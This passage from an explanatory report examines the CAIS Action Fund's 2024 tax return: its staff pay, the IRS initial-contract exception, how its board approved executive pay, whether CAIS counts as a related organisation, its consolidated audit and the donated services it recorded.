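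CAIS AF had four employees in 2024. After Krovi's pay and Calvin's salary, about $112,000 in wages remains for the other two, an average of about $56,000 each. They were probably junior, part-time or employed for only part of the year. Payroll tax and benefits made up the remaining $42,204 of staff costs.

The staff has changed since then. Brian McGrail, a former Commerce Department adviser, was CAIS AF's policy lead and senior counsel when he spoke at a Harvard event in November 2025, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Brian McGrail*. He has also left for Encode, according to Encode's *Brian McGrail*. In November 2026, the CAIS Action Fund's *Action Fund Team* page listed only Krovi, though it may not include everyone on the payroll.

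### The initial contract exception

Federal law penalizes insiders who receive more from a charity or a 501(c)(4) than their work is worth. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) call such an insider a "disqualified person," meaning anyone who could exercise substantial influence over the organization in the previous five years, including directors and chief executives. The insider owes a tax of 25 percent of the excess, and another 200 percent if they don't correct it in time. Managers who knowingly approve the payment can owe 10 percent of the excess, up to a combined $20,000.

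If a fair package for Krovi's job were $250,000 (an invented figure), the excess in 2024 would be $43,975. The first tax would be about $11,000 and the second about $88,000.

CAIS AF's position is that these rules don't apply to Krovi's pay, because he received it under an "initial contract." The reasoning behind this exception is that someone who has no influence over an organization yet can't use it to get an inflated salary. The exception has four conditions:

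1. The person must be an outsider immediately before signing. CAIS AF says Krovi was not a director or officer and had no substantial influence.
2. The contract must be written and binding. CAIS AF says it hired Krovi under a written contract, negotiated at arm's length before he started work.
3. The payments must be fixed, either as an amount or by a formula that leaves nobody any discretion. CAIS AF says the contract set out his salary, benefits and any possible bonus, and it reported no payments that weren't fixed.
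4. The original contract must still be in force. An extension, a renewal or a more than incidental change in pay generally creates a new contract, and by then the employee is an insider.

CAIS AF's explanation is weakest on the last condition. If an employer can end a contract without the employee's consent and without a substantial penalty, the IRS treats the contract as new from the earliest date the termination could take effect. Most American employment is "at will," meaning either side can end it at any time. If Krovi's contract worked that way, the exception could have lapsed before 2024 began. CAIS AF did not describe the contract's termination terms.

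Even without the exception, no one would owe tax if Krovi's pay was reasonable, meaning what similar organizations would ordinarily pay for similar work. CAIS AF reported using a compensation survey, an independent consultant and written employment contracts to set the pay. According to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule J (Form 990)* (2024), "written employment contract" here means contracts used for comparison, such as those of executives in similar jobs or Krovi's own contracts with other employers. Using these methods is decent evidence that the pay was in a normal range, though the return doesn't include the salaries that CAIS AF compared.

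### The board and its approval of the pay

CAIS AF had two voting directors at the end of 2024 and counted one of them as independent. The data on Siviq don't show which people were directors, but the return lists only Krovi, Calvin and Hendrycks. The independent director must be Hendrycks, because an independent director can't be a paid employee. The other is almost certainly Krovi. The expense line for officers' and directors' pay is $293,975, exactly what Krovi received, so CAIS AF did not count Calvin as a director.

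The board was larger in 2023. Intellispect lists five people as trustees that year: Krovi; Hendrycks, the president; Bri Treece, the secretary; Kelsey Lawler, the treasurer until December; and Anthony Barrett, who then replaced Lawler. Only Krovi was paid. Treece worked 15 hours a week and Hendrycks worked five.

The board therefore shrank from four people to two within a year. CAIS AF reported no significant changes to its governing documents in 2024, so its bylaws presumably already allowed a board of two. The 2024 return lists no secretary or treasurer, although California requires nonprofit corporations to have a secretary and either a treasurer or a chief financial officer. One of the three people listed may also have held those posts, or the list may be incomplete.

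With a board this small, Hendrycks would have had to approve Krovi's pay alone, because a director with a stake in the decision can't take part. CAIS AF's answers about that approval are not fully consistent. It answered "Yes" when asked whether its process for setting the executive director's pay included approval by directors without a conflict, and it said its policy required "written approval by a disinterested board." But on Schedule J, it left the box for board approval empty and wrote that "management" had reviewed comparable pay before approving the contract.

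Timing could explain part of this. The "Yes" answer is for 2024, while the account of management's review is about Krovi's hiring in September 2023, so the board might have reviewed his pay after he started. The IRS asks organizations to state the year of the last review, but CAIS AF's note doesn't give one.

CAIS AF also answered "Yes" to the same question about its other paid officers and key employees, though it seems to have had none. The instructions call for a "No" in that case. The note on board approval therefore looks more like standard wording than a record of a particular decision.

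If directors without a conflict of interest approve a salary after studying comparable ones, and promptly document their reasons, the IRS must presume the salary is reasonable unless it can show otherwise. CAIS AF reported that it had not followed this procedure for Krovi's contract. The procedure is optional, but if the initial contract exception fails, CAIS AF would have to defend the salary without that presumption.

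CAIS AF also said it had policies on conflicts of interest, whistleblowers and document retention. Federal tax law generally doesn't require them. CAIS AF has two directors and one of them runs the staff, so the policies depend heavily on the other director.

### Whether CAIS is a "related organization"

Hendrycks is also the executive director of CAIS, and CAIS AF gave CAIS's website as its own on the 2024 return. Yet it answered "No" when asked whether it had a related organization. For tax purposes, two organizations are generally related only if one controls the other or the same people control both.

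Nonprofits have no shareholders, so the IRS looks at their boards. According to the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*, one nonprofit controls another in either of these situations:

- It can remove and replace a majority of the other's directors, or has a continuing power to appoint or elect a majority.
- Its own officers, directors, employees or agents make up a majority of the other's board.

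CAIS does not seem to meet either test for 2024. CAIS AF reported that it had no members and that nobody outside its board could appoint a director or had to approve the board's decisions. If so, CAIS had no formal power to choose the board. Under an earlier edition of the instructions, reproduced in OMB.report's *Schedule R*, a parent can also exercise such a power through its own officers, but it must still have that power.

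Hendrycks held one of the two seats, which is not a majority. If Krovi had also been an employee or agent of CAIS, the correct answer would have been "Yes."

A relationship counts if it existed "at any time during the tax year," so changes to the board could matter too. The board had four directors at the end of 2023, so a majority would have required three from CAIS. The returns don't give the directors' other jobs. If Treece and Barrett had stayed on into 2024, the 2024 return should have listed them, so the two-person board was probably in place from the start of that year.

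Had CAIS AF answered "Yes," it would have had to name CAIS on Schedule R, the attachment for related organizations, and in some cases disclose dealings between the two, such as shared offices or employees. It would also have had to report Hendrycks's pay from CAIS. A director paid as an employee of a related organization doesn't count as independent, so Hendrycks would have lost that status and CAIS AF would have had no independent directors.

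He also counts as independent only if CAIS did not pay him for his five hours a week at CAIS AF. CAIS AF reported that no outside organization paid any of the people it listed for their work at CAIS AF.

### The consolidated audit

CAIS AF reported that auditors examined its 2024 accounts only on a consolidated basis. Consolidated accounts present two or more organizations as if they were one. The other organization is very probably CAIS, although the return doesn't name it.

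This can be consistent with the "No" about related organizations because accountants define control more broadly than the IRS does. Under ASC 958, the US accounting standard for nonprofits, control means being able to direct another organization's management and policies through ownership, a contract or other means. "Economic interest" also matters under the standard. A nonprofit has an economic interest in another organization if that organization holds significant resources that it must use for the nonprofit's purposes, or if the nonprofit is responsible for that organization's debts.

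A nonprofit must combine its accounts with another's if it is the other's sole member, or if it can appoint a majority of the other's board and also has an economic interest in it. If it has an economic interest but controls the other in some other way, such as through an affiliation agreement, it may choose whether to combine them. It can't combine them if it has an economic interest but no control.

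According to CAIS AF's answers, it has no sole member and no outside party appoints its board, so CAIS could control it only by agreement. If a contract let CAIS direct CAIS AF's policies, and CAIS also had an economic interest in it, CAIS could consolidate the accounts without meeting the IRS's test of control, and both answers on the return would be correct. Otherwise, one of the answers is wrong.

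The audited revenue that CAIS AF reconciled with its return is far too small to include CAIS's revenue, so it probably comes from a part of the consolidated accounts that shows CAIS AF alone.

CAIS's audited accounts should settle the matter, since such accounts normally explain which organizations they cover and why. California requires charities with revenue of at least $2 million to have an audit and make the results available to the public. CAIS's own Form 990 is another check. The IRS's test of control gives the same result whichever organization applies it, so if CAIS listed CAIS AF as a related organization for 2024, one of the two returns is wrong.

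### Who donated the services

CAIS AF recorded $98,798 in donated services and facilities in its audited accounts, equal to about 4 percent of the spending it reported on its return. It did not identify the donor or describe what it received.

CAIS is the most likely source. It had the staff for tasks such as bookkeeping and hiring, and accounting rules generally require a nonprofit to record the value of free work by an affiliate's staff. Office space is another possibility. CAIS AF reported no rent in 2023, when it had two employees, and $17,540 in 2024, less than $1,500 a month for an organization based in downtown San Francisco. But the source could also be a law firm working for free, or several different donors.

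Hendrycks's unpaid work could account for only part of the total. At the rate CAIS paid its executive director, five hours a week for a year would be worth about $40,000.

If CAIS was the donor, the gift could count toward its own lobbying limit. A charity that gives free resources to a lobbying organization may have to count them as its own lobbying spending, unless it restricts them to other uses. The gift is small compared with the lobbying allowance that a charity of CAIS's size can opt into.
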